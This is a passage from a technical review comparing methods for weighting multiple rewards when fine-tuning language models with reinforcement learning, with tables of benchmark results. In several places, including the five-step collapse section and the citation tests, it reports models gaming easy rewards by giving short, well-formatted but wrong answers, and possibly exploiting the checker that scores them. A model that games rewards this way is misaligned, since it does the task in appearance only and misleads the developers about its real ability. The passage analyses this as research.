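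Under both methods, the smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness, whereas GRPO's correctness score started to decline again after about 400 steps. So GDPO reduced the dominance of the easy reward but didn't prevent it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, normalising each reward separately didn't prevent a complete collapse either. Those experiments used MO-GRPO, an earlier version of the idea without the batch step, and a 200-token limit, which is much easier to meet with a bare guess than with a full solution.

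Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit on AIME under either GRPO or GDPO, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation. When nearly every answer is already short enough, even weak pressure may keep them short. A weight of 0.25 did produce more overlong answers.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. With equal weights, the total is then 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct long one and 2 for a correct short one, the same proportions as in Trust-Anchored Gating. On AIME, the model trained with GRPO on this reward got 53.3% right and exceeded the length limit 29.2% of the time. The model trained with GDPO got 57.7% right, more than the original model, and exceeded the limit 12.3% of the time. Changing the length weight also had more predictable effects with this reward.

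A final experiment trained the same model on programming problems. With one reward for passing tests and another for brevity, given only if all tests passed, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four test sets. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's share of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower and its share of overlong answers was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower.

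### Helpfulness and harmlessness with GD²PO

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from GDPO's separate advantages and discards responses whose advantages conflict. If a response has an advantage of +1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, the sum is zero, the same as for an average response. The hard version discards every response whose advantages have opposite signs, while the soft version discards a response only if too much of the signal cancels. Both versions also shrink the update for prompts where few responses remain.

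They trained two models on prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of mostly everyday instructions, and scored the answers with the same two reward models used in training. The table shows each score averaged over three sets of test prompts.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B helpful | Llama-3.2-3B harmless | Qwen2.5-7B helpful | Qwen2.5-7B harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.17 | 6.34 | 4.87 | 5.98 |
| GDPO | 5.22 | 6.30 | 5.06 | 6.14 |
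| GD²PO, hard | **5.27** | **6.35** | **5.16** | **6.24** |
| GD²PO, soft | 5.22 | 6.34 | 5.15 | 6.19 |

On Qwen, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both objectives. On Llama, it scored slightly higher on helpfulness but slightly lower on harmlessness. The hard version of GD²PO had the highest scores throughout, but its lead over GRPO on Llama was only 0.10 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. The paper doesn't report how much the scores varied across runs for this task. The models were also tested on the same rewards used to train them, so we can't tell from the scores whether they were exploiting those rewards.

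Discarding conflicts may also be a bad idea for dangerous requests, where the two rewards disagree about both refusals and compliant answers. The hard version would discard both kinds of response, so the model would learn little about when to refuse. This problem would rarely show up on everyday prompts.

The tool-calling experiments in the same paper also compare GDPO with GRPO. With rewards for correctness and length, GDPO was less accurate than GRPO on two of three models. With a format reward added, it was more accurate on all three, by 0.1 to 7.6 points. GDPO's advantage therefore depends on both the set of rewards and the model.

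### Max-min across tasks

GRPO creates a related difficulty when the weights apply to tasks instead of objectives. All the responses in a group answer the same prompt, so they belong to the same task. If a task's rewards are multiplied by its weight before the normalisation, the normalisation cancels the weight. The weight has to be applied after the normalisation or used to change how many prompts come from each task.

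Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, take the second approach. They want a high average reward across $K$ tasks, with no two tasks more than $\varepsilon$ apart. They relax this into a game in which an adversary chooses task weights $z$ but pays for moving away from equal ones:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{z\in\Delta}\ \sum_k z_k J_k(\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_k\Big|z_k-\frac1K\Big|.$$

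The cost is $\varepsilon$ times the share of weight that the adversary moves. It therefore pays to take weight from a task only if that task's reward is more than $\varepsilon$ above the lowest. For a fixed model, the result is

$$\frac1K\sum_k\min\big(J_k,\ J_{\min}+\varepsilon\big).$$

With rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, strict max-min ($\varepsilon=0$) puts all the weight on the last task. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, the weights are 0, 0.33 and 0.67, so only the task that is far ahead gets no weight.

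The strict version did badly in practice. Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown (writing an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number), Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC (inferring a rule from examples). The weights soon collapsed onto whichever task was worst and jumped when another fell behind. Countdown got almost no weight for most of the run. With only a very weak pull towards equal weights, even the worst task, which the strict rule is meant to help, ended with low accuracy.

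### The update and the sampler

The algorithm does not solve the relaxed game directly. It scores each task by $s_k = I_k+\lambda J_k$, where $J_k$ is the task's reward and $I_k$ is how much the last policy update improved its GRPO objective. The weights are the softmax of a set of numbers $\xi$, which means that each weight is proportional to $e^{\xi_k}$. The update is

$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k-\beta\,z_k\Big(s_k-\sum_j z_j s_j\Big).$$

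Tasks with below-average scores gain weight. Suppose the three tasks with rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have equal weights, and the worst task has just improved by 0.1 while the others have not changed. With $\lambda=0.2$, the scores are 0.16, 0.10 and 0.14, so the middle task gains weight and the worst task loses a little. With $\lambda=1.2$, the scores are 0.96, 0.60 and 0.34, so the worst task gains the most. A larger $\lambda$ brings the method closer to strict max-min.

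Ramesh and colleagues use the task's actual reward in this score because the GRPO objective is a poor guide to performance. It can be zero both when every response is right and when every response is wrong.

Those two cases cause another problem, since a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update. This happened much more often on ARC than on Zebra. When Ramesh and colleagues changed the weights without correcting for it, ARC had a weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the prompts that contributed to the update. Their sampler keeps drawing prompts until each task's share of these contributing prompts matches its weight or it reaches a limit on redraws.

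The next table separates the effect of the weights from that of the sampler. DAPO is a version of GRPO that filters out prompts with no learning signal and changes the clipping.

| Method | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| Moving weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Equal weights with the sampler | 54.6% | 68.9% |
| Moving weights with the sampler ($\lambda=0.25$) | **58.8%** | above DAPO |

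The full method beat GRPO by 28.5 points on the worst task, but most of this gain came from the sampler, which handles uninformative prompts. Adjusting the weights added 4.2 points over using the sampler with equal weights. Without the sampler, adjusting the weights improved the worst task but lowered the average substantially.

The full method took about 10% longer per step than DAPO but reached 50% worst-task accuracy in 39 hours instead of 98. With nine tasks, made by splitting each puzzle into three levels of difficulty, its worst-task accuracy was 46.3% at $\lambda=1.2$, about 6 points above DAPO and 16 above GRPO. Raising $\lambda$ improved accuracy on the worst task but lowered the average. On a mixture of mathematics, ARC and science questions, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the full method reached 37.6% on its worst task, compared with 25.0% with DAPO and 15.0% with GRPO.

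A simpler remedy is to base the weights on rewards alone and pull them more strongly towards equality. With three tasks, this matched the full method on the worst task and had a higher average. With nine, it did less well, and too strong a pull left the worst-task score below DAPO's. Developers must tune a setting for either remedy. The best values of $\lambda$ for the worst task ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 across these experiments.

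### Harder prompts and more samples

Group DRO can also shift training between easy and hard prompts within one task. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts mathematics prompts into bins by how often the model has recently solved them in eight tries. One method gives more weight to bins with a high average loss. It multiplies the advantages by these weights after normalisation, so the weights don't cancel out. A separate method keeps the total number of responses fixed but samples more of them for prompts where the outcome is uncertain.

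On Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the first method raised the chance of solving a problem within eight tries by a relative 9% to 13% compared with GRPO, and the second by a relative 9% to 11%. Panaganti and colleagues did not combine the two methods.

The first method sets its weights using the GRPO loss, which Ramesh and colleagues consider an unreliable signal for this purpose. Before the policy has changed, the advantages in each group average to zero, so the loss differs between bins only through the KL penalty. The gains suggest that the weights were useful, but it is unclear how closely they tracked difficulty.

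### Before or after the normalisation

When using GRPO, a developer can apply Fast RL's mirror descent weights to either the raw or the normalised rewards. None of these studies compares the two for mirror descent, so what follows is inference from the formulas and the results above.

Suppose correctness averages 0.02 and brevity 0.40. With a step size of 0.1, 80 max-min updates would reduce the weight on brevity from 0.50 to about 0.05. In a group of eight with three short responses and no correct ones, weighting the rewards before normalisation would still give the short responses an advantage of +1.29. Applying the weights after normalisation, as in GDPO's formula, would give +0.06 before the batch step. On hard prompts, max-min weights therefore probably need to come after normalisation. DRBO and AMRP combine GDPO with adaptive weights.

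Neither position helps on prompts where all eight responses are wrong. The weight on correctness would keep rising without affecting those prompts, as ARC's weight did when its share of useful prompts fell behind.

In either position, the weights must still respond to raw rewards on a common scale, since normalisation removes the reward levels that max-min compares.

Late weighting also has drawbacks. Dividing by the spread makes a tiny difference between responses count as much as a large one, so a nearly constant reward could add mostly noise, and max-min would amplify that noise if the reward were also the lowest. The no-regret guarantee also doesn't directly apply, because it assumes that the policy maximises the weighted average of the rewards, and dividing by a different number for each prompt changes that objective. Leaving out the division would remove this mismatch with the theory,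 but the version without it never learned the format in the tool-calling test.

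## DRBO and AMRP: weighting by level, volatility and progress

Max-min training gives the most weight to the lowest reward, but a low reward doesn't always mean that more weight would help. The metric may be strict, like the BLEU score that never rose above 0.004 in Fast RL's dialogue experiment, or the model may already be close to the best it can do. Several recent methods therefore also measure whether a reward is still improving, how much it varies between responses, or how far it is from its maximum.

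### DRBO's inverse and delta rules

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, propose two ways to set the weights, under the name Dynamic Reward Balancing Optimization. Let $\bar R_k$ be the average of reward $k$ over the run so far, $\Delta\bar R_k$ the latest change in that average, and $W_k$ a priority that the developer chooses in advance. The rules are

$$\text{inverse: } w_k \propto \frac{W_k}{1+\bar R_k+b_k}, \qquad \text{delta: } w_k \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{W_k(\Delta\bar R_k+b_k)}{\tau}\Big),$$

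where $b_k$ is an exploration bonus and $\tau$ is a temperature.

The inverse rule favours low rewards, as max-min does, but much less strongly. With rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, equal priorities and no bonus, the weights are 0.27, 0.32 and 0.41, and they stay the same unless the rewards change. With the same rewards, mirror descent with a step size of 1 puts a weight of 0.79 on the lowest reward after five steps. If all the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the inverse rule never gives one objective more than twice the weight of another.

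Chen and colleagues also standardise each reward first, using the mean and standard deviation of 200 samples, which makes different metrics easier to compare. If those samples come from the starting model, every reward starts at about zero, and the rule favours whichever objective has improved least. A reward that starts at 0.999 and can't rise would then gain weight as the others improve, the same problem COVER had with harmlessness.

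The delta rule favours the reward that is rising fastest, on the theory that it has the most potential. Easy rewards also tend to rise fastest, so this rule could make their dominance worse.

The exploration bonus is $b_k=\sqrt{2\ln t/n_k}$, where $t$ is the number of steps and $n_k$ is how often the algorithm has drawn objective $k$ at random. Bandit algorithms use this bonus to try options they have little data on, but DRBO already measures every reward at every step. In the inverse rule, the bonus has the opposite effect, because a rarely drawn objective gets a larger denominator and so less weight. In the delta rule, the bonus can be much larger than the change in average reward. After 100 steps, an objective drawn 33 times has a bonus of about 0.53, while a single step rarely changes a 100-step average by much more than 0.01.

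Chen and colleagues tested both rules on question answering and online shopping tasks. In ASQA and ELI5, the model answers questions from retrieved passages, with rewards for fluency, correctness and citations. Shopping MMLU has eight kinds of shopping task, each with its own reward. The table gives the average score across the rewards.

| Test and model | Untrained | Equal weights | Inverse | Delta |
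|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Llama-2-7B | 44.46 | 46.11 | 47.11 | **47.56** |
| ASQA, Llama-3-8B | 43.62 | 48.71 | **49.15** | 47.68 |
| ELI5, Llama-2-7B | 28.07 | 32.58 | 31.65 | **32.62** |
| ELI5, Llama-3-8B | 35.32 | 36.46 | **36.92** | 36.84 |
| Shopping, Llama-3.2-1B | **36.92** | 34.67 | 36.31 | 34.00 |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.19 | 38.93 | **39.52** | 38.20 |
| Shopping, Llama-3-8B | 48.27 | 45.88 | **51.58** | 48.29 |

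The inverse rule beat equal weights in six of the seven rows, and the delta rule in four. On ASQA and ELI5, the inverse rule also raised the lowest of the three scores every time, by 0.3 to 2.9 points, but most of these gains are small. The paper reports the inverse rule's ASQA results for Llama-3-8B twice, and the second set averages 48.63, slightly below equal weights.

The clearest gain is 5.7 points for Llama-3-8B on the shopping tasks, where equal weights made the model worse than before training. Chen and colleagues' significance tests for these tasks compare the inverse rule with the untrained model, not with equal weights. The four random seeds gave identical multiple-choice accuracy, so they probably affected only answer generation, not training.

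Priorities could matter more than the weighting rule. Doubling the priority of one shopping task raised the average for Llama-3.2-1B from 36.31 to 39.27, a larger gain than came from switching from equal weights to the inverse rule.

### Rewarding a larger Pareto front

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* proposes two methods that don't depend directly on which reward is lowest. The first keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the composite reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that depends on *hypervolume*, the size of the region of possible scores that at least one saved model matches or beats.

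Suppose the only saved model scores 0.6 and 0.5 on two objectives. It covers an area of 0.30. A new model that scores 0.5 and 0.7 adds 0.10 to that area, and the factor for the next batch is

$$0.5+1.5\tanh(0.10)\approx 0.65.$$

If the new model had added nothing, the factor would have been 0.5.

The factor is the same for every response in a batch, so it changes the size of the update but not the balance between objectives. Under standard GRPO it should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Yet the method's largest accuracy gain over fixed weights came from a GRPO run. Unless the implementation skipped that division, the gain was probably due to chance, and the similar gains under other algorithms could be too.

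The second method does change the weights. It measures the influence of each objective as the inner product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients:

$$I_k=\Big\langle \nabla J_k,\ \sum_j\nabla J_j\Big\rangle, \qquad w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}{\sum_j w_j e^{\eta I_j/\mu}}.$$

The update has the same exponential form as mirror descent in Fast RL, but it gives more weight to objectives whose gradients are large and point in similar directions to the others. This can be the opposite of what max-min would do. In the earlier example, four objectives had the same gradient, and the gradient for harmlessness was at 120 degrees to it. If all the gradients have length 1, each of the four objectives has an influence of 3.5 and harmlessness has an influence of −1. With $\eta/\mu=0.1$, one update lowers the weight on harmlessness from 0.20 to 0.14, whereas MGDA would raise it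 to 0.50.

This method did well on mathematics, where accuracy and clarity support each other. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, averaged over the Pareto-optimal models saved during each run.

| Algorithm and weighting | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best fixed weighting for accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| GRPO, gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
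| REINFORCE, best fixed weighting for accuracy | 0.764 | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| REINFORCE, gradient-based | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO, best fixed weighting for accuracy | 0.830 | 824 | 0.940 |
| RLOO, gradient-based | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

RLOO is another policy gradient algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The gradient-based method gave shorter and clearer answers under all three algorithms, with higher accuracy under REINFORCE and slightly lower accuracy under RLOO. The weights do not obviously explain these results. The answers were shorter even though the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, lower than in any of the fixed weightings.

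The paper also reports better trade-offs between accuracy and security on SafeSQL, where models must write database code that resists injection attacks, but shows them only in plots. Gains were limited for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, which lost accuracy whenever their answers got shorter. The method relies on objectives helping each other, so it helps little when they really conflict.

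### A collapse in five steps

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the sum of the three rewards rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards must therefore have risen by about 0.70 in total, more than four times the drop in accuracy, and most responses were now short and correctly formatted but wrong.

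Once that happens, recovery is difficult, because many groups of responses contain no correct answer to reinforce.

This collapse is surprising because the length reward gives full marks to any response of up to 2,800 tokens and falls to zero at 3,000, so the model gains nothing directly by shortening a 1,000-token answer. The result suggests that a fixed limit isn't enough to avoid the trouble with Lu and Jiang's conciseness reward. The model probably moved to short answers because long reasoning sometimes hit the 3,000-token cap before it had closed the required tags, which lost it both the format and the length reward.

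### AMRP's three signals

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), combines three signals. For each reward it keeps a running mean $\mu_k$, a running standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and the latest change in the mean, $\Delta_k$. With $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means and $\mathrm{softplus}(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$, the signals are

$$S_k=\mathrm{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_k)\big), \quad V_k=1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\epsilon}, \quad P_k=\mathrm{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_k).$$

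The *shortfall* $S_k$ is large when a reward is below the average of the others. The *volatility* $V_k$ is large when a reward varies a lot relative to its mean. The *progress* term $P_k$ is larger when a reward has stalled or is falling. Each weight is proportional to $a_kS_kV_kP_k$, where $a_k$ is an optional priority, normally 1.

The next table works through an invented example with the settings from the mathematics experiments, $\lambda=1$ and $k_s=k_p=5$. Each reward in the example is either 0 or 1.

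| | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Latest change in the mean | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Shortfall | 2.13 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Volatility | 3.00 | 1.33 | 1.65 |
| Progress | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Share of the weight under AMRP | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Share under DRBO's inverse rule, no bonus | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

AMRP's weights respond much more strongly than the inverse rule's to the same rewards, so comparing the two methods tests how strongly the weights respond as well as which signals they use.

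The three signals also overlap. For a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, $\sigma/\mu$ equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which rises as the mean reward falls. In the example, volatility therefore adds to the effect of the shortfall, while progress hardly matters. Without progress, the weight on accuracy would be 0.86 instead of 0.87. Like max-min, AMRP also assumes that the rewards are on comparable scales.

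### Equal weights, the inverse rule and AMRP

Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP against equal weights and both DRBO rules on mathematics, question answering with citations, and open-ended requests. They scaled all the rewards to between 0 and 1 for training, but the table shows test scores out of 100. The mathematics scores are accuracy, format and length, and the citation scores are correctness and citation quality. The score for open-ended requests is the average of helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

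| Setting | Equal weights | Inverse rule | AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 37.5 / 94.4 / 94.2 | 43.5 / 97.0 / 96.9 | 60.7 / 70.2 / 69.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B, GDPO | 52.5 / 86.2 / 85.8 | 43.0 / 99.6 / 99.6 | 57.2 / 66.4 / 65.8 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B, PPO | 54.3 / 53.5 / 55.8 | 55.7 / 2.4 / 58.8 | 57.8 / 49.3 / 59.4 |
| Maths, DeepSeek-Math-7B, GRPO | 15.9 / 97.8 / 97.8 | 16.0 / 93.2 / 94.3 | 18.6 / 97.2 / 97.1 |
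| Citations, Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 38.4 / 63.7 | 40.0 / 75.2 | 43.7 / 74.6 |
| Citations, Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 37.4 / 81.0 | 53.1 / 79.1 | 65.7 / 85.4 |
| Open-ended, Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 78.92 | 78.74 | 79.50 |
| Open-ended, Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 81.01 | 80.79 | 81.55 |

AMRP had the best accuracy in every mathematics setting. With Qwen3-4B, this came with worse format and length scores under both GRPO and GDPO. Under GRPO, its three scores averaged 66.8, well below the 75.4 for equal weights, but its lowest score was 23 points higher than the lowest for equal weights. Which result is better depends on the aim, though few developers would want perfect formatting if the answers were wrong. This model's accuracy was 55.9 before training, so equal weights and the inverse rule both made it much worse at mathematics.

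The inverse rule was unreliable. It raised accuracy by 6 points under GRPO but lowered it by almost 10 under GDPO, which normalises each reward before weighting it. Under PPO, it did not stop the format score from falling to 2.4. The rule can at most double the weight of a failing reward relative to a perfect one, so it may have been too weak to reverse that decline.

The result under GDPO is harder to explain. The rule may have started by favouring the wrong objective, format. On the test problems, the untrained model scored 25.6 for format and about 56 for both accuracy and length. A rule based on levels would therefore favour format first, as would max-min, and short answers are the easiest way to get the format right. AMRP would also start with format, but it can shift weight back to accuracy much more strongly once accuracy falls behind.

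AMRP's results also suggest that adaptive weights may not have to come after GRPO's normalisation. Under GRPO, AMRP weights the raw rewards, and it still did at least as well as under GDPO. The cancellation problem is worst when a group contains no correct answers, and this model may have been good enough at mathematics that such groups were less common.

In the citation tests, equal weights favoured citations over correctness. In one published example, the model cites a retrieved passage containing the correct answer, Rob Davies, but its response only describes the Department of Trade and Industry. Both adaptive methods improved correctness. The largest gain was on ELI5 with Llama-3.1-8B, where correctness was 21.7 before training, 14.8 with equal weights, 49.7 with the inverse rule and 65.3 with AMRP. The same automatic checker provided the reward and the test score, so part of this gain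 could come from answers that exploit the checker.

On open-ended requests, AMRP beat equal weights by only 0.5 to 0.6 points. One reward model produced all three scores, and they mostly rise together, which leaves little for adaptive weighting to improve. By the covariance law, if two rewards have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, putting all the weight on one still raises the other at 90% of the rate that training on it directly would. Adaptive weighting can therefore help much only when the rewards are less strongly correlated.

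### A fixed weighting that favours accuracy

Much of the damage from equal weights comes from treating format and length as if they mattered as much as accuracy. Yuan and colleagues therefore also tried giving accuracy half the weight and the other two rewards a quarter each. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B under GRPO.

| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
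| DRBO's inverse rule | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| DRBO's delta rule | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| Fixed weights that favour accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP, starting from those weights | 57.4 | 78.1 | 76.9 |
| AMRP, with those weights as priorities | 60.2 | 69.8 | 68.7 |
| AMRP with no priorities | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

The accuracy-heavy fixed weighting beat equal weights and the inverse rule on all three scores. With three rewards between 0 and 1 and no bonus, the inverse rule can't put more than half the weight on accuracy, which makes this result less surprising. The delta rule did better than the inverse rule here, but in the citation tests its average was lower than that of equal weights for both models.

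AMRP was still far more accurate than this fixed weighting, but it can put much more than half the weight on accuracy. The experiment doesn't include a fixed weighting with 80% or 90% on accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from moving the weights. The priorities didn't clearly help, since AMRP scored slightly higher without them on all three measures.

Small differences in these tables probably mean little, because the main results come from single training runs. AIME makes up a third of the average accuracy but has only 30 problems. Yuan and colleagues copied each problem 32 times, but the model answered every copy at temperature 0, so the copies add almost no new information. Removing any one of AMRP's signals lowered average accuracy by 3.6 to 4.5 points, mostly because the model solved two to four fewer AIME problems. Removing the progress signal lowered it by 3.6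 points, although that signal normally changes the weights by only a few percent.

The default settings were also the best of the twelve that Yuan and colleagues tested. The other eleven averaged 57.4, which is 1.5 points above the untrained model and 20 above equal weights. The evidence that AMRP avoids the collapse is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves on the model's original accuracy.

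### Weighting by variation

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, which uses only one signal. It weights each reward in proportion to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean in the current batch. The idea is that the model has little left to learn from a reward on which all the responses score about the same.

The tool-calling task from *GDPO* shows why a developer might not guess the right weights in advance. In He and colleagues' run, correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, while format was only starting to improve, even though correctness sounds harder. SAW then moved weight to format, which plateaued earlier than it did under equal weights.

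SAW's measured gains were small. Across two model sizes, it raised tool-calling accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points over GRPO and by 0.2 to 1.0 points over GDPO. On summaries scored out of 20, it raised the total from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The gradient-based method from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* achieved similar results, but it made each training step 159% to 189% slower, while SAW added less than 3% to the step time.

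Doubling a reward doesn't change SAW's ratio, but adding a constant does. A reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a ratio of 0.5, and adding 3 to every score reduces it to 0.125. SAW therefore only partly solves the problem of comparing rewards on different scales. This sensitivity to added constants matters for learned reward models, as He and colleagues warn, because these models often have no known minimum. They tested SAW with only two rewards at a time.

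### Weighting by room for improvement

*Focal Reward* adapts the weights in a rubric, a list of criteria on which an AI judge scores each response. For each prompt, it estimates the share $P_k$ of full marks that the model's better responses earn on criterion $k$, and multiplies the criterion's original weight by $(1-P_k+\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A criterion with full marks gets almost no weight, and the multiplier for a criterion at 50% is about 25 times the multiplier for one at 90%.

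The paper also tests Min-Score, a baseline built around the lowest-scoring criterion. The table gives average results over six benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Min-Score | Equal weights | Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 40.6 | 43.5 | **45.7** |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 58.0 | **60.0** |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 | 61.3 | 65.5 | **67.9** |

*Focal Reward* beat equal weights by about 2 points with each model, while Min-Score scored 3 to 4 points below equal weights. This is some of the most direct evidence against concentrating on the worst score. With many criteria, the lowest score may come from a minor requirement or a mistake by the judge, and the other criteria then have little influence. Focal Reward still favours weak criteria, but spreads the weight over all of them.

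Focal Reward mainly improved the low-scoring criteria it was meant to improve. In the general domain, the average on criteria where the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored below 5 out of 10 rose from 3.24 to 5.24 with fixed weights and to 5.71 with Focal Reward. The two methods scored almost the same on easy criteria. Computing the new weights once and then freezing them lowered the average on four benchmarks from 48.6 to 46.0, about the same as with equal weights. The gain therefore seems to depend on updating the weights during training, although fixed weights based on the average of those updates might have done better than the initial ones.

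*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also weights each reward by its room for improvement. Its method, SA-MRPO, first normalises each reward, as GDPO does, and then multiplies that reward's weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the average reward as a share of its possible range. If $s_k$ is 0.2 for accuracy, 0.9 for format and 0.7 for length, and $\gamma=0.75$, the relative weights are 0.59, 0.12 and 0.28.

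They compared it with several of the other methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using rewards for correctness and length, and trained with each method two or three times. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests, with the standard deviation across runs. *DVAO* (2026) weights rewards by their variance.

| Method | Accuracy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8 | 2,212 |
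| GRPO | 33.2 ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GD²PO | 39.5 ± 0.8 | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0 ± 2.2 | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6 ± 1.0 | 487 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 45.3 ± 2.7 | 574 |
| SAW | 47.4 ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | **49.9 ± 2.1** | 856 |

SAW and SA-MRPO were clearly more accurate than GDPO with fixed weights, though their answers were about 75% longer. Only SA-MRPO had a higher average than the untrained model, and its lead over SAW is within the variation between runs. DVAO did worse than GDPO here, although it had the highest accuracy reward of the methods compared in its own experiments on two Qwen3 models. The variance of a 0-or-1 reward is highest when half the responses succeed, so DVAO may give too little weight to correctness on hard problems.

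The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much of the easier reward to give up. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 increased the correctness reward from 0.533 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.923 to 0.899. In a separate set of 15 comparisons with GDPO, SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 but exceeded the length limit more often in 10.

Wang and colleagues warn that training cannot always raise a reward that is far below its maximum. BLEU is one example, and a faulty reward model that scores everything low presents the same problem. *JudgePanel* (2026) replaces the maximum with a target for each reward and sets the weights from the gap to that target. This would work well for BLEU if the developer knew what a good score was, but the developer has to choose the targets, as with the limits in Safe RLHF.

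Harmlessness could be a harder case because a model that correctly refuses dangerous requests will seem to have plenty of room to become more helpful on them, even though much of that improvement would require complying. Yuan and colleagues leave safety to future work, and the experiments with DRBO, SAW and SA-MRPO have no reward for harmlessness either.
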